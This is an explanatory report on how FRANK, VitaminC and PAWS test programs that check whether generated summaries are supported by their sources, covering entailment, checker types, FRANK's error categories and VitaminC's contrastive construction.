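# Entailment benchmarks for checking the factual consistency of generated summaries: what FRANK, VitaminC and PAWS measure

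## How a program checks a summary against its source

Programs that summarize news articles or answer questions from a set of documents often write sentences that the documents do not support. Researchers have built other programs to catch these sentences. Such a program takes the source text and the generated text, and returns a score or a verdict on whether the source supports the generated text. Papers usually call it a metric or a fact verifier; this report uses "checker" for both. Checkers also make mistakes, so researchers test them on collections of text pairs that people have already labelled. FRANK, VitaminC and PAWS are three of these collections. Papers report scores on them side by side, although researchers built them for different purposes and from very different texts.

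### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Take a short, invented news item:

> The town council of Aldmoor voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. The work will start in March and last about six months. Buses will use the ring road until the bridge reopens.

Suppose that three summarization programs each produce one sentence from it.

| Candidate summary | Relation | Verdict |
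|---|---|---|
| Aldmoor is going to shut its Mill Street bridge for repairs. | entailment | consistent |
| Aldmoor's council turned down a plan to close the Mill Street bridge. | contradiction | inconsistent |
| The repairs to the Mill Street bridge will cost £4 million. | neutral | inconsistent |

The article entails the first summary, meaning that if the article is true, so is the summary. It contradicts the second, since they cannot both be true of the same vote. It is neutral towards the third because it neither confirms nor rules out what that summary says about the cost. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding which of these relations holds between a first text, the premise, and a second, the hypothesis.

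Most NLI models learn the task from sentences that paid workers wrote for the purpose. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a training set of 433,000 pairs. Each worker saw a premise and wrote three new sentences: one that had to be true if the premise was, one that had to be false, and one that could be either. Workers could use what they knew about the world, so the standard is what an ordinary reader would infer, not what strict logic would prove. For example, "about six months" entails "about half a year" even if the text doesn't state the conversion. Entailment also has a direction. The Aldmoor article entails the first summary, but the summary does not entail the article, which also mentions the buses and the month. Two sentences that entail each other are paraphrases.

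The line between contradiction and neutral is less firm than it looks in the table. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) compare a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but are neutral if there were two boats. Always assuming a single event gives absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. The researchers therefore tied each pair to the caption of a single photograph, but their annotators still agreed less about neutral pairs than about contradictions (0.60 against 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

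The distinction between neutral and contradiction hardly matters when checking a summary. As a summary, the £4 million sentence would mislead readers about the article as much as the sentence saying that the council turned the plan down. Factual consistency requires the article to support the summary, and it supports neither sentence. A checker built on an NLI model can therefore use the probability of entailment as its score and ignore the other two probabilities. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tried adding the contradiction probability with three different NLI models, and their results changed by at most one percentage point.

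### Consistent with the source, or true

If the repairs really will cost £4 million, and the town's website has that figure, the third summary is true but still inconsistent with the article. Conversely, if the council voted on Monday and the newspaper got the day wrong, a summary that repeats "Tuesday" is false but consistent with the article.

Benchmark builders mostly choose, on purpose, to test only whether the source supports a text, not whether the text is true. *TRUE* (2022), which put 11 labelled datasets into one format, counts a text as consistent only if the source supports all its factual content, regardless of whether that content is true in the real world. The paper's reason is that people's judgments about the world vary with their knowledge and beliefs, whereas two people can look at the same source. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in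 Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, likewise judge a summary only against its source article. VitaminC includes some invented evidence, so that a model will get the item wrong if it answers from facts it learned in training.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) make a decent case against this strictness in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They argue that a summary may include information missing from its source if the information is true and makes the summary better. In one of their examples, a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, but one program's summary and the BBC journalist's own both gave it correctly. Human writers often add background. In 77% of the BBC's one-sentence summaries, all three annotators marked the same word or words as unsupported by the article.

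The same study also gives a practical reason to be strict. Over 90% of the outside information that the programs added was false, so a checker that flagged everything unsupported by the source would seldom have flagged something true. That finding applies to programs from 2020, though, and checking against outside sources instead of the source alone can change whether human or model summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four methods that break a summary into single claims and look each one up in outside sources. Human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, whereas earlier work that checked only against the source had found the models' summaries more consistent. The two results are compatible because a true background detail added by a journalist counts as correct when checked against outside sources but as an error when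 checked only against the source.

### Checkers and benchmarks

Testing happens at two levels, which the field's vocabulary makes easy to confuse. At the first level, someone runs a checker on the Aldmoor article and a summary, and the checker gives the summary a score, such as 0.93. The average score over a few thousand summaries is a measure of the program that wrote them.

At the second level, a researcher tests the checker itself by running it on pairs that people have already labelled and comparing its output with their labels. The labelled pairs and the rule for turning agreement into a score make up a benchmark. Because papers call the checker a metric, they call this second level "meta-evaluation", and a results table may have metrics as its columns and a different metric, the agreement score, in its cells.

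If the three Aldmoor pairs were a benchmark, a program that always answered "inconsistent" would get two of them right, so the scoring rule has to account for the mix of labels. Laban and colleagues gathered six datasets in which the share of consistent summaries ranged from 6% to 91%. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent items and on inconsistent items, and gives a program that always answers "inconsistent" 50%. A benchmark also tests only for the kinds of errors it contains. If none of the test pairs contains a swapped name, a high score is no evidence that the checker notices swapped names.

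### The main kinds of checker

The oldest approach counts shared words. ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, measures how many words and short word sequences two texts have in common. BERTScore also matches words with similar meanings. Neither detects factual errors well. "Buses will use the bridge until the ring road reopens" contains exactly the words of the last Aldmoor sentence but reverses the situation. Maynez and colleagues correlated automatic scores with human judgments of whether the article supported the summary. The correlations were below 0.20 for ROUGE and BERTScore, and 0.43 for the entailment probability from an NLI model. Those ROUGE scores compared each summary with the journalist's summary. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) report in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that similarity scores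 come closer to the other methods when the comparison is with the source document.

The second kind of checker is an NLI model. It takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and outputs the probability that the source entails the summary.

A third kind of checker uses one model to write questions whose answers are phrases in the summary, and a second model to answer the same questions from the source. It then compares each pair of answers and combines the comparisons into a score. Given "the repairs will cost £4 million", it would produce the question "How much will the repairs cost?", find no answer in the article and lower the summary's score. This method is slow. On one graphics processor, Laban and colleagues processed 20 to 40 documents a minute with question-based checkers, and about 430 with their own NLI-based one. It also fails when the question misses the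 error. One summarization program in the study by Maynez and colleagues wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer, "coal", matched the article.

The method improved considerably with larger models. *TRUE* averaged its results over nine datasets, on which the best NLI model scored 81.5 and the best question-based checker 80.7, compared with 63.8 for plain word overlap and 50 for chance. The two leading methods made errors on different items, and averaging the scores of three checkers raised the result to 86.0. Ye and colleagues consider any single checker unreliable, so they train summarizers only on pairs of summaries that all their checkers rank in the same order.

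Other researchers train a small model just for this job. It is hard to find enough inconsistent summaries to train it on, so researchers usually create them. FactCC, an early example, learned from sentences corrupted by simple rules, such as inserting a negation. In tests by Laban and colleagues, it reached 75.9% balanced accuracy on its own dataset and 59.4% on FRANK, which suggests that it had learned the rules better than it had learned to find errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) replaced the rules with GPT-4, which wrote more realistic errors, including some that a reader can detect only by combining several sentences. The resulting model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

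The last kind of checker is a prompted large language model, which needs no special training. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), the prompt for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash defined a hallucination as information the article does not support. The models had to give a short reason and the exact words at fault, or "none". *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared a prompting method on GPT-4o with question-based and trained checkers in six domains, and prompting agreed best with the human labels in four of them. Trained checkers are still used alongside prompted ones, as in *PrefixNLI* (2025), which reports results from a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4.1.

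### Why a whole article is harder than a sentence

The first attempts to check summaries with NLI models failed. In one attempt described by Laban and colleagues, existing models reached 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute the failure to differences in text length. In the caption data of Bowman and colleagues, premises average 14 words and hypotheses 8, and premises in MultiNLI average 22 words. A news article can run to fifty sentences, and its summary often has three.

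The main example from Laban and colleagues pairs a four-sentence article with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. Given both texts whole, an NLI model wrongly put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then ran the same model on all twelve pairs of one article sentence with one summary sentence, and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest for the unsupported sentence.

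Across the six datasets, splitting the texts raised the balanced accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on single sentences, and to 71.2% with the article in two-sentence blocks. A model also trained on VitaminC scored 72.1% without splitting, and splitting the texts made almost no difference.

Splitting also has drawbacks. "The Mill Street bridge will close in March" follows from the Aldmoor article, but only from its first two sentences together, so a checker that looks at one source sentence at a time will find no support for it. The sentence scores must also be combined. Laban and colleagues' simplest version takes the average, which is 0.67 in their example, and one false sentence would lower the average even less in a longer summary. Taking the lowest score instead would catch more of these cases but raise more false alarms. A common compromise is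 to split the summary and leave the source whole. *PrefixNLI* does this with MiniCheck and reports the share of summary sentences that the document entails.

In 2022, the three best checkers in *TRUE* still lost accuracy when the source was longer than about 200 words. This included the one that splits its input, although the other two performed better than expected on sources of more than 500 words. In the versions of the datasets that *TRUE* uses, the average source text has 548 words and punctuation marks in FRANK, 28 in VitaminC and 21 in PAWS, so of the three, only FRANK tests whether a checker can find the relevant passage in a long article.

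FRANK contains 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. Annotators marked every sentence as correct or as containing one or more types of error. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, which contains more than 400,000 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence taken from before or after a factual edit. Each pair is labelled by whether the sentence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information. PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Each pair is labelled as a paraphrase or not.

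## FRANK: errors that summarization models made

FRANK's labels include the type of each error in a machine-written summary. When Pagnoni and colleagues built it, most labelled collections of such summaries recorded only whether a summary was consistent with its article. Knowing the error types helps developers fix a summarization model, because a model that mixes up names needs a different fix from one that invents details. It also helps researchers find out which kinds of error a checker misses.

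Unlike FactCC's rule-generated training errors, the errors in FRANK are mistakes that nine summarization systems made on news articles. Each type of error is therefore about as common in FRANK as in those systems' output, and some types are very rare.

### Articles, systems and annotators

The articles come from two standard datasets. CNN/DailyMail pairs news stories with the bullet-point highlights that the two outlets printed beside them. XSum removes the first line of each BBC story and uses it as a one-sentence summary of the rest. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) traces the unsupported background information in XSum summaries to this removal, because the rest of the story often doesn't repeat what the first line said. In one of the paper's examples, the first line of a cycling report names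 the European track championships and Paris, and neither appears in the remaining text. A system trained on such pairs learns to write things that the article doesn't contain.

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from each dataset and collected summaries of them that existing systems had written. Five systems produced 1,250 summaries for CNN/DailyMail, and four produced 1,000 for XSum, which Maynez and colleagues had labelled earlier. Together the summaries contain 4,942 sentences, about four fifths of them from CNN/DailyMail, where a summary has three sentences on average.

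Three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each sentence, with the whole summary in view. They first decided whether the sentence was factual. If it wasn't, they chose one or more categories of error. The researchers had first tried asking workers to rate the whole summary, but the workers agreed less with each other and the ratings didn't show where the error was.

Workers had to complete a tutorial and score at least 85% on a test containing every category. During the job, they also had to identify which of three names did not occur in the article, and the researchers inserted artificially altered sentences into the summaries. The researchers blocked anyone who failed the question about names or got fewer than half of the altered sentences right. Bonuses for good work cut the share of blocked workers from 30% to under 10%.

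FRANK counts a sentence as wrong if at least two of its three annotators found an error, and a summary as wrong if it has at least one wrong sentence. It also gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, the share of its sentences that are not wrong, so a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence gets 0.67. An XSum summary has only one sentence, so it can only get 0 or 1. Later collections such as *TRUE* replaced these judgments and scores with one consistent/inconsistent label.

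### The seven categories

Six of the categories follow from a simple analysis of what a sentence does. A sentence describes an event or a state with a predicate, usually a verb, which has main participants and often circumstances such as time and place. In "The town council of Aldmoor voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge", the council and the bridge are participants and Tuesday is a circumstance. A summary can get the predicate, a participant or a circumstance wrong. It can also make mistakes in referring back to something or connecting two events, or include content that isn't in the article. The seventh category is for sentences too garbled to check.

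The table applies the definitions to the Aldmoor article, in which the repairs start in March and buses use the ring road until the bridge reopens.

| Category | What is wrong | Example | Relation to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the action or relation | The council voted on Tuesday to demolish the Mill Street bridge. | contradiction |
| Entity | a main participant, or a property of one | The council voted on Tuesday to close the ring road for repairs. | contradiction |
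| Circumstance | time, place, manner or degree of certainty | The work on the bridge will start in May. | contradiction |
| Coreference | a pronoun or other reference with a wrong antecedent, or none | The bridge will close for repairs. They voted on Tuesday. | neither: "they" refers to nobody |
| Discourse link | the order of two events, or the causal connection between them | The repairs will start once the bridge has reopened. | contradiction |
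| Out of article | content that the article does not contain | The repairs to the bridge will cost £4 million. | unsupported addition |
| Grammatical | grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning | The bridge voted have been March repairs. | neither: there is no claim to check |

Pagnoni and colleagues put these errors into three groups. Predicate, entity and circumstance errors are "semantic frame" errors, which occur within a single statement. Coreference and discourse-link errors are "discourse" errors, which involve more than one statement. Out-of-article and grammatical errors are "content verifiability" errors, because the annotator cannot check the sentence against the article.

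The last column of the table holds for these examples, but errors in the same FRANK category can have different relations to the article. A pronoun that refers to the wrong person makes a definite false claim, so it contradicts the article. An invented causal link between two real events may be unsupported rather than contradicted. Entity errors vary most. "The county council voted to close the bridge" is an entity error because it names the wrong participant, but it also introduces outside information, since the Aldmoor article never mentions a county council.

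FRANK's categories mostly record which part of a sentence is wrong, which often leaves open where the wrong content came from. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* when they merged the error labels of four datasets. They wanted to separate "intrinsic" errors, which distort what the source contains, from "extrinsic" errors, which add to it. They counted FRANK's entity, predicate and out-of-article errors as extrinsic, and found on inspection that FRANK's categories had converted less accurately than the labels of the other three datasets. In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) counted only FRANK's out-of-article errors as extrinsic.

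It is also unclear whether grammatical errors belong in a test of factual consistency. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) adopted the other six categories for their dataset but dropped grammatical errors because they considered them a matter of fluency.

### How far the annotators agreed

The three workers reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. On average, 91% of them sided with the majority. Three people answering a yes/no question either all agree or split two to one, so the workers must have split on roughly a quarter of the sentences.

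The three annotators agreed less on the type of error. Among sentences that all three had marked as wrong, the kappa for the error category was 0.39. This figure leaves out sentences where they disagreed about whether there was an error, so it is a generous estimate of their agreement.

The highest agreement figure in the paper is 0.86, between the workers' majority verdict and one expert. Earlier researchers had got 0.65 from three crowd workers and at most 0.74 from larger groups, so the categories and the training probably helped. But the 0.86 figure is based on only 201 sentences and a single expert. A comparison with another team's labels is less favourable. Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries to which FRANK's annotators and those of Maynez and colleagues, working independently, had given opposite verdicts.

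Pagnoni and colleagues found that when two workers chose the same category and the third disagreed, the third often saw no error, for every category except out of article. This was most common for coreference errors, at 69.7%. The researchers think that someone who has just read the article fills in who is meant without noticing, even though the instructions warned of this. A sentence needs two votes to count as wrong, so FRANK probably contains more coreference errors than its labels record.

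Workers also confused predicate errors, and to a lesser degree circumstance errors, with out-of-article errors. For example, if the article reports a vote to close the bridge and the summary reports a vote to sell it, one reader will see a wrong verb and another will see a sale the article never mentioned.

### Which systems made which errors

At least one error appeared in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. In the table below, BERTSum, BART and BERTS2S started from a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, while the other systems learned only from the news data.

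| Dataset | System | Summaries with an error | Most common categories among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Seq2Seq | 74.8% | entity 46%, grammatical 24% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bottom-Up | 62.6% | entity 56%, grammatical 21% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSum | 27.2% | entity 37%, coreference 23% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 26.5% | entity 46%, coreference 39% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 23.8% | coreference 33%, entity 25% |
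| XSum | Pointer-generator | 96.9% | out of article 34%, entity 28% |
| XSum | TranS2S | 96.9% | out of article 44%, entity 32% |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 89.8% | out of article 45%, entity 24% |
| XSum | BERTS2S | 83.7% | out of article 38%, entity 25% |

FRANK includes pointer-generator summaries from both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The model can copy words from the article, and on CNN/DailyMail it often copies whole sentences, which makes errors less likely. Apart from wrong entities, its most typical error there is a copied pronoun whose antecedent is missing from the summary. XSum summaries have to be newly written sentences, and almost all of the ones it generated contained factual errors.

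Pretraining reduced errors within single statements, so coreference and link errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain in BERTSum and BART summaries. XSum summaries have almost no errors of either type, because a one-sentence summary has no other sentence to refer back to.

(The error rates in the table all match fractions of 147 for CNN/DailyMail and of 98 for XSum, so they probably cover only part of the 250 articles in each set. This would also explain why the paper puts the overall error rate at 60%. Rates of 43% and 92% on the full 1,250 and 1,000 summaries would give about 65%.)

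### Why the raw correlation misleads

One way to test a checker on FRANK is to compute the correlation between its scores and the human scores. This correlation can easily mislead because the error rates of the two datasets in FRANK are so far apart, at 43% and 92%. A program that ignored the article and gave every three-sentence summary a 1 and every one-sentence summary a 0 would only be recognizing the dataset. Its output would still correlate with the consistent/inconsistent labels at about 0.5, although it couldn't tell a consistent summary from an inconsistent one within either dataset. Differences between summarization systems can inflate the correlation in the same way. A checker that penalizes clumsy writing will give Seq2Seq low scores, and Seq2Seq also happens to make many factual errors.

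Pagnoni and colleagues saw this in their own data when they plotted the scores of FEQA, a question-based checker, against the human scores. A line fitted to all the summaries sloped clearly upwards, but lines fitted to each system's summaries separately were almost flat.

Their remedy is partial correlation. Let $M_i$ be the checker's score for summary $i$ and $H_i$ the human score, and let $s$ be the system that wrote the summary, with the two pointer-generators counted separately. From each score, subtract the average for that system:

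$$\Delta M_i = M_i - \bar{M}_s, \qquad \Delta H_i = H_i - \bar{H}_s$$

The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between $\Delta M$ and $\Delta H$. The paper describes this as a regression on system and dataset, which is equivalent. A checker now gets credit only if, among summaries by the same system, it gives higher scores to the more accurate ones. The program that recognizes datasets gets none, since all its differences are zero.

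Later papers have often gone back to raw correlations, which are much higher. Song and colleagues report 0.84 for QAFactEval, another question-based checker, across both halves of FRANK combined. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) reports correlations within each half for the same checker: 0.65 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.31 on XSum. The two teams ran the checker separately, so other differences may contribute, but much of the 0.84 probably comes from distinguishing the two halves. The correlations within each half are still not partial correlations, because each half mixes several systems.

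Accuracy figures have the same weakness. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 76.5% on FRANK with consistent/inconsistent labels. A rule that called every CNN/DailyMail summary consistent and every XSum summary inconsistent would score about 76% on the full dataset. GPT-5 surely doesn't work that way, and there is decent evidence that weaker models don't either. Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on each half separately, and it scored 75% on CNN/DailyMail and 74% on XSum. The rule would score exactly 50% on each half, so separate scores are a better measure of a model's ability to find errors than a single pooled score.

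Partial correlation removes real differences in accuracy between systems, so a checker gets no credit for correctly giving less accurate systems lower scores. Someone who only wants to rank summarization systems might prefer to keep that information. FRANK is poorly suited to testing how well checkers rank systems, because it has only nine systems and a wide gap between its halves. When Song and colleagues compared the systems' average scores with the human ranking, their GPT-4 checker had a rank correlation of 0.950, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, had 0.947.

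### What the 2021 checkers could detect

The first results on FRANK were low. The table gives partial Pearson correlations for seven of the checkers that Pagnoni and colleagues tried.

| Checker | Method | Both halves | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | similarity of each summary word to its closest match in the article | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | entailment, learned from errors made by rule | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
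| DAE | entailment, tested for each grammatical link between words | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | words shared with the reference summary | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| OpenIE | matching of subject, relation and object | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| QAGS | questions and answers | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | questions and answers | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

These figures are now out of date, and even at the time the order of the metrics depended on which correlation statistic was used. By Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the summaries, FactCC led with 0.30 and BERTScore precision had 0.24. DAE was at a disadvantage on CNN/DailyMail because it could read only a limited length of text, so the researchers had to cut off parts of the articles.

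It is odd that BERTScore, a similarity score, ranks at the top, and the error categories help examine this result. Pagnoni and colleagues took one group of errors at a time, treated those errors as correct, and recomputed the partial correlation. If the correlation falls, the checker had been giving low scores to summaries with those errors. If it stays the same or rises, the checker had not been detecting them.

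BERTScore's correlation came mainly from content verifiability errors. This makes sense, since a word from outside the article has no close match in it, while a swapped name usually does. FactCC did best of all the metrics on semantic frame errors, which resemble the errors in its training data. It had almost no success with discourse errors, even though its training data included swapped pronouns. DAE did best on discourse errors, while both question-based checkers had a negative result. The researchers suspect that the checkers' question generators had learned to produce questions mainly about entities.

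XSum's many out-of-article errors may also explain why FactCC and DAE did much worse there than on CNN/DailyMail. FRANK gives this explanation, and it is plausible for FactCC because the errors in its training data were mostly distortions of the source. But the XSum and CNN/DailyMail data also differ in length, style and summarization systems, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of error type.

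Guo and colleagues repeated the test a year later with BERTScore, a newer similarity method called BARTScore, and a version of DAE retrained on human-labelled errors. All three generally did worst on discourse errors. The new DAE was the best of them on content verifiability errors but unsatisfactory on the other two groups, so it did not keep the earlier DAE's lead on discourse errors. Guo and colleagues also report positive results for BERTScore and BARTScore on discourse errors in XSum, but these are weak evidence because the XSum half has almost no discourse errors.

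The test is limited because the number of errors in a group restricts how much relabelling them can change the correlation. A small effect may mean that the checker misses those errors, or just that there were few of them.

### Error types that are rare in FRANK

Across all systems, 36% of the incorrect summaries have an entity error and 27% have an out-of-article error. Predicate, circumstance, coreference and grammatical errors each occur in 10 to 13%, and discourse-link errors in 3%. A checker with a high partial correlation, or with high scores on each half, can tell which of two news summaries by the same system is better supported by its article. It must be fairly good at spotting wrong entities and outside information, but it can be bad at spotting discourse-link errors, such as events in the wrong order. If it missed every summary with a link error, its accuracy on inconsistent summaries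 would fall by at most three percentage points, and its balanced accuracy by at most 1.5.

FRANK contains few examples of the rarer error types. Song and colleagues set aside 3,885 of its sentences for training and counted 41 link errors, 141 predicate errors and 142 circumstance errors among them. The original paper's breakdown for BART is based on even fewer examples. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 24 summaries, in which case the 4% with a link error is one summary.

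Most researchers who have used the categories since have found some of them too rare to study. Tang and colleagues excluded discourse errors from their analysis because they were uncommon, and *FRSUM* (2022) merges coreference, link and grammatical errors into one class for the same reason. Lee and colleagues asked language models to name the type of error before correcting a summary. They could draw conclusions only about predicate, entity and out-of-article errors, because the models too rarely named the other four types correctly.

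Song and colleagues reported results for each category. GPT-4 classified 64% of entity errors and 19% of link errors correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among seven types. A smaller model they trained on FRANK classified none of the link errors correctly. However, classifying an error is harder than detecting it, because a checker that labels a link error as a predicate error has still detected an error. The same GPT-4 checker reached 86.4% balanced accuracy when it only had to decide whether a sentence contained an error.

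One way around the shortage is to write the missing errors on purpose. For *BUMP* (2022), people edited correct summaries to insert errors of chosen types. They still preferred some types to others, and the dataset may have too few coreference errors for a significant comparison between checkers. Bai and colleagues had language models write the errors instead, and people then checked them. For a link error, the model reversed the order or causal direction of two events without changing the events themselves. The resulting test set has 30 link errors. GPT-4o correctly identified one of them, GPT-5 five and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight. By contrast, GPT-4o identified 80% of the predicate errors. Bai and colleagues' own checker, trained on errors made in the same way, identified over 85% of the link errors. FRANK has only a few dozen link errors, which is hardly enough to establish whether the checker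 would do as well on those that summarization systems make by accident.

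## VitaminC: the same claim before and after a factual edit

A checker can do well on FRANK partly by detecting features that tend to accompany errors, such as one system's clumsy style. VitaminC has far fewer of these cues because it pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence that differ in one fact, and the right verdict depends on which version the checker gets. Schuster and colleagues built it for fact verification, which means judging a claim against evidence, rather than for summaries. They designed it to address a flaw in FEVER, a widely used fact-verification dataset, and also made a third of VitaminC's pairs from FEVER.

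### Claims that give away their own label

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators read a sentence from the introduction of a Wikipedia page and wrote short claims about the page's subject. They then altered these claims by rewording or negating them, replacing a name or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators compared each claim with Wikipedia and labelled it supported, refuted or "not enough information" (NEI). For supported and refuted claims, they also selected the sentences that justified the label.

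In trials for FEVER, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim other than by adding "not". The researchers redesigned the interface to discourage this, but the wording of a FEVER claim still often reveals its label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims, and 90% of those of "yet to", were in refuted claims. They also trained a BERT classifier on the claims without the evidence, and it labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, where guessing would give 33.3%.

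Some of that advantage could come from knowledge, since a model trained on a lot of text may have learned where an actor was born. To check, the researchers trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, so most of this classifier's advantage came from the wording. Knowledge may have helped BERT more, because it was pretrained on Wikipedia.

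*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports an even starker result for supported and refuted claims only. A RoBERTa model that saw only the claim reached 79.1% accuracy, and one that also saw the evidence reached 92.2%. Someone who knew only the second figure would overestimate how well the model compares claims with evidence, because most of its accuracy was available from the claim alone.

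To remedy this, Schuster, Shah and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence, stating a contrary fact, for each original claim and its evidence. In one case, Tim Roth is an English actor in the original claim and evidence and an American actor in the new ones. Each claim agrees with one evidence sentence and conflicts with the other, which makes four pairs. A leading FEVER system was 58.7% accurate on the newly written claim-evidence pairs, compared with 81.8% on FEVER's own.

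The researchers wrote only 956 pairs, including the originals, because they considered such a training set too expensive to write by hand. But Wikipedia editors constantly produce contrasting sentences. The 2019 paper mentions the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was correct until she won one that July. A fact-checking program that reads her Wikipedia page should change its verdict on the claim once an editor adds the win.

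### From an edit to four labelled pairs

For VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues collected revisions of English Wikipedia articles and stored each edited sentence as it stood before and after the edit. Most edits fix spelling, style or links without changing any fact, so the researchers trained a classifier to select about 305,000 likely factual edits. Annotators judged 107,056 of these, or 35%, to be real changes of fact.

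For each of these edits, annotators tried to write one claim that the old sentence supported and the new sentence refuted, and another for which the reverse was true. Where an outright contradiction was not possible, the version that didn't support the claim was labeled "not enough information" (NEI).

One of the paper's examples is an edit to a sentence about Toyota Prius sales. The table shows how such an edit becomes four items, using simplified, invented figures. The original sentence is "Toyota has sold 3.4 million Prius cars worldwide." The edit changes the figure to 3.7 million.

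| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota has sold fewer than 3.5 million Prius cars. | before the edit (3.4 million) | supported |
| Toyota has sold fewer than 3.5 million Prius cars. | after the edit (3.7 million) | refuted |
| Toyota has sold more than 3.5 million Prius cars. | before the edit (3.4 million) | refuted |
| Toyota has sold more than 3.5 million Prius cars. | after the edit (3.7 million) | supported |

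Neither claim repeats a figure from the evidence. Annotators were instructed to avoid copying exact values where possible, because otherwise the supporting sentence would usually share more words with the claim than the refuting sentence would. A checker that counts shared words gives each claim in the table the same score with either version of the evidence. To label all four claim-evidence pairs correctly, a checker has to determine that 3.4 is less than 3.5 and 3.7 is more.

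Now suppose an editor only adds a clause, "most of them in Japan". The new sentence supports the claim "Most Prius cars have been sold in Japan", but the old one doesn't include where the cars were sold, so it is NEI for this claim. The old sentence also supports no natural opposite claim, so edits like this give two labelled pairs instead of four.

The line between "refuted" and NEI can be hard to draw, and it depends on what annotators may assume. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Shakira is Canadian." A sentence calling her a Colombian singer seems to refute this claim, but people can have two citizenships. FEVER's annotators were therefore supposed to choose NEI unless they found something more explicit, such as a refused application for Canadian citizenship.

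The Wikipedia edits gave 325,724 pairs, an average of three per edit. If every claim appears with both versions of its sentence, about half of the edits must have produced two claims and the rest one.

### The synthetic third

Editors mostly change facts such as sales figures, case counts and sports records, and rarely need to update a person's birthplace. A checker should respond to the evidence for both kinds of fact, so Schuster and colleagues added 163,180 pairs made from FEVER, using the method of the 2019 test set. Given a false FEVER claim, an annotator rewrote the refuting sentence to support the claim. The annotator then wrote a new claim that the original sentence supported and the rewritten one refuted. True claims went through the same process with the labels reversed.

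These rewritten sentences are VitaminC's invented evidence. A model will get the item wrong if it relies on its training data, in which Tim Roth is English, instead of the evidence, in which he is American.

VitaminC has 488,904 pairs, a third of them synthetic. A result on "VitaminC" can refer to the whole dataset or only to the Wikipedia edits, which more often require comparing quantities. The synthetic pairs more often require the model to set aside what it has learned about a well-known person or place.

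### Why a checker has to read the evidence

Take any claim $c$ from VitaminC with its two evidence sentences $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let $y$ be the correct label. By construction,

$$y(c, e_1) \neq y(c, e_2).$$

A checker that reads only the claim $c$ gives the same verdict $f(c)$ before and after the edit. On a supported/refuted pair, that verdict can match at most one of the two labels, so the checker's accuracy is at most 50%. Phrases like "did not" don't help it predict the label, because every claim that contains them appears once with each label.

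The same limit applies when one version supports the claim and the other is NEI. The two labels still differ, so one fixed answer can be right only once per pair. A program that always answers "supported" gets exactly 50% on complete pairs of either kind. When Schuster and colleagues tested a claim-only model on VitaminC, it reached 50%, the most the design allows for such a model.

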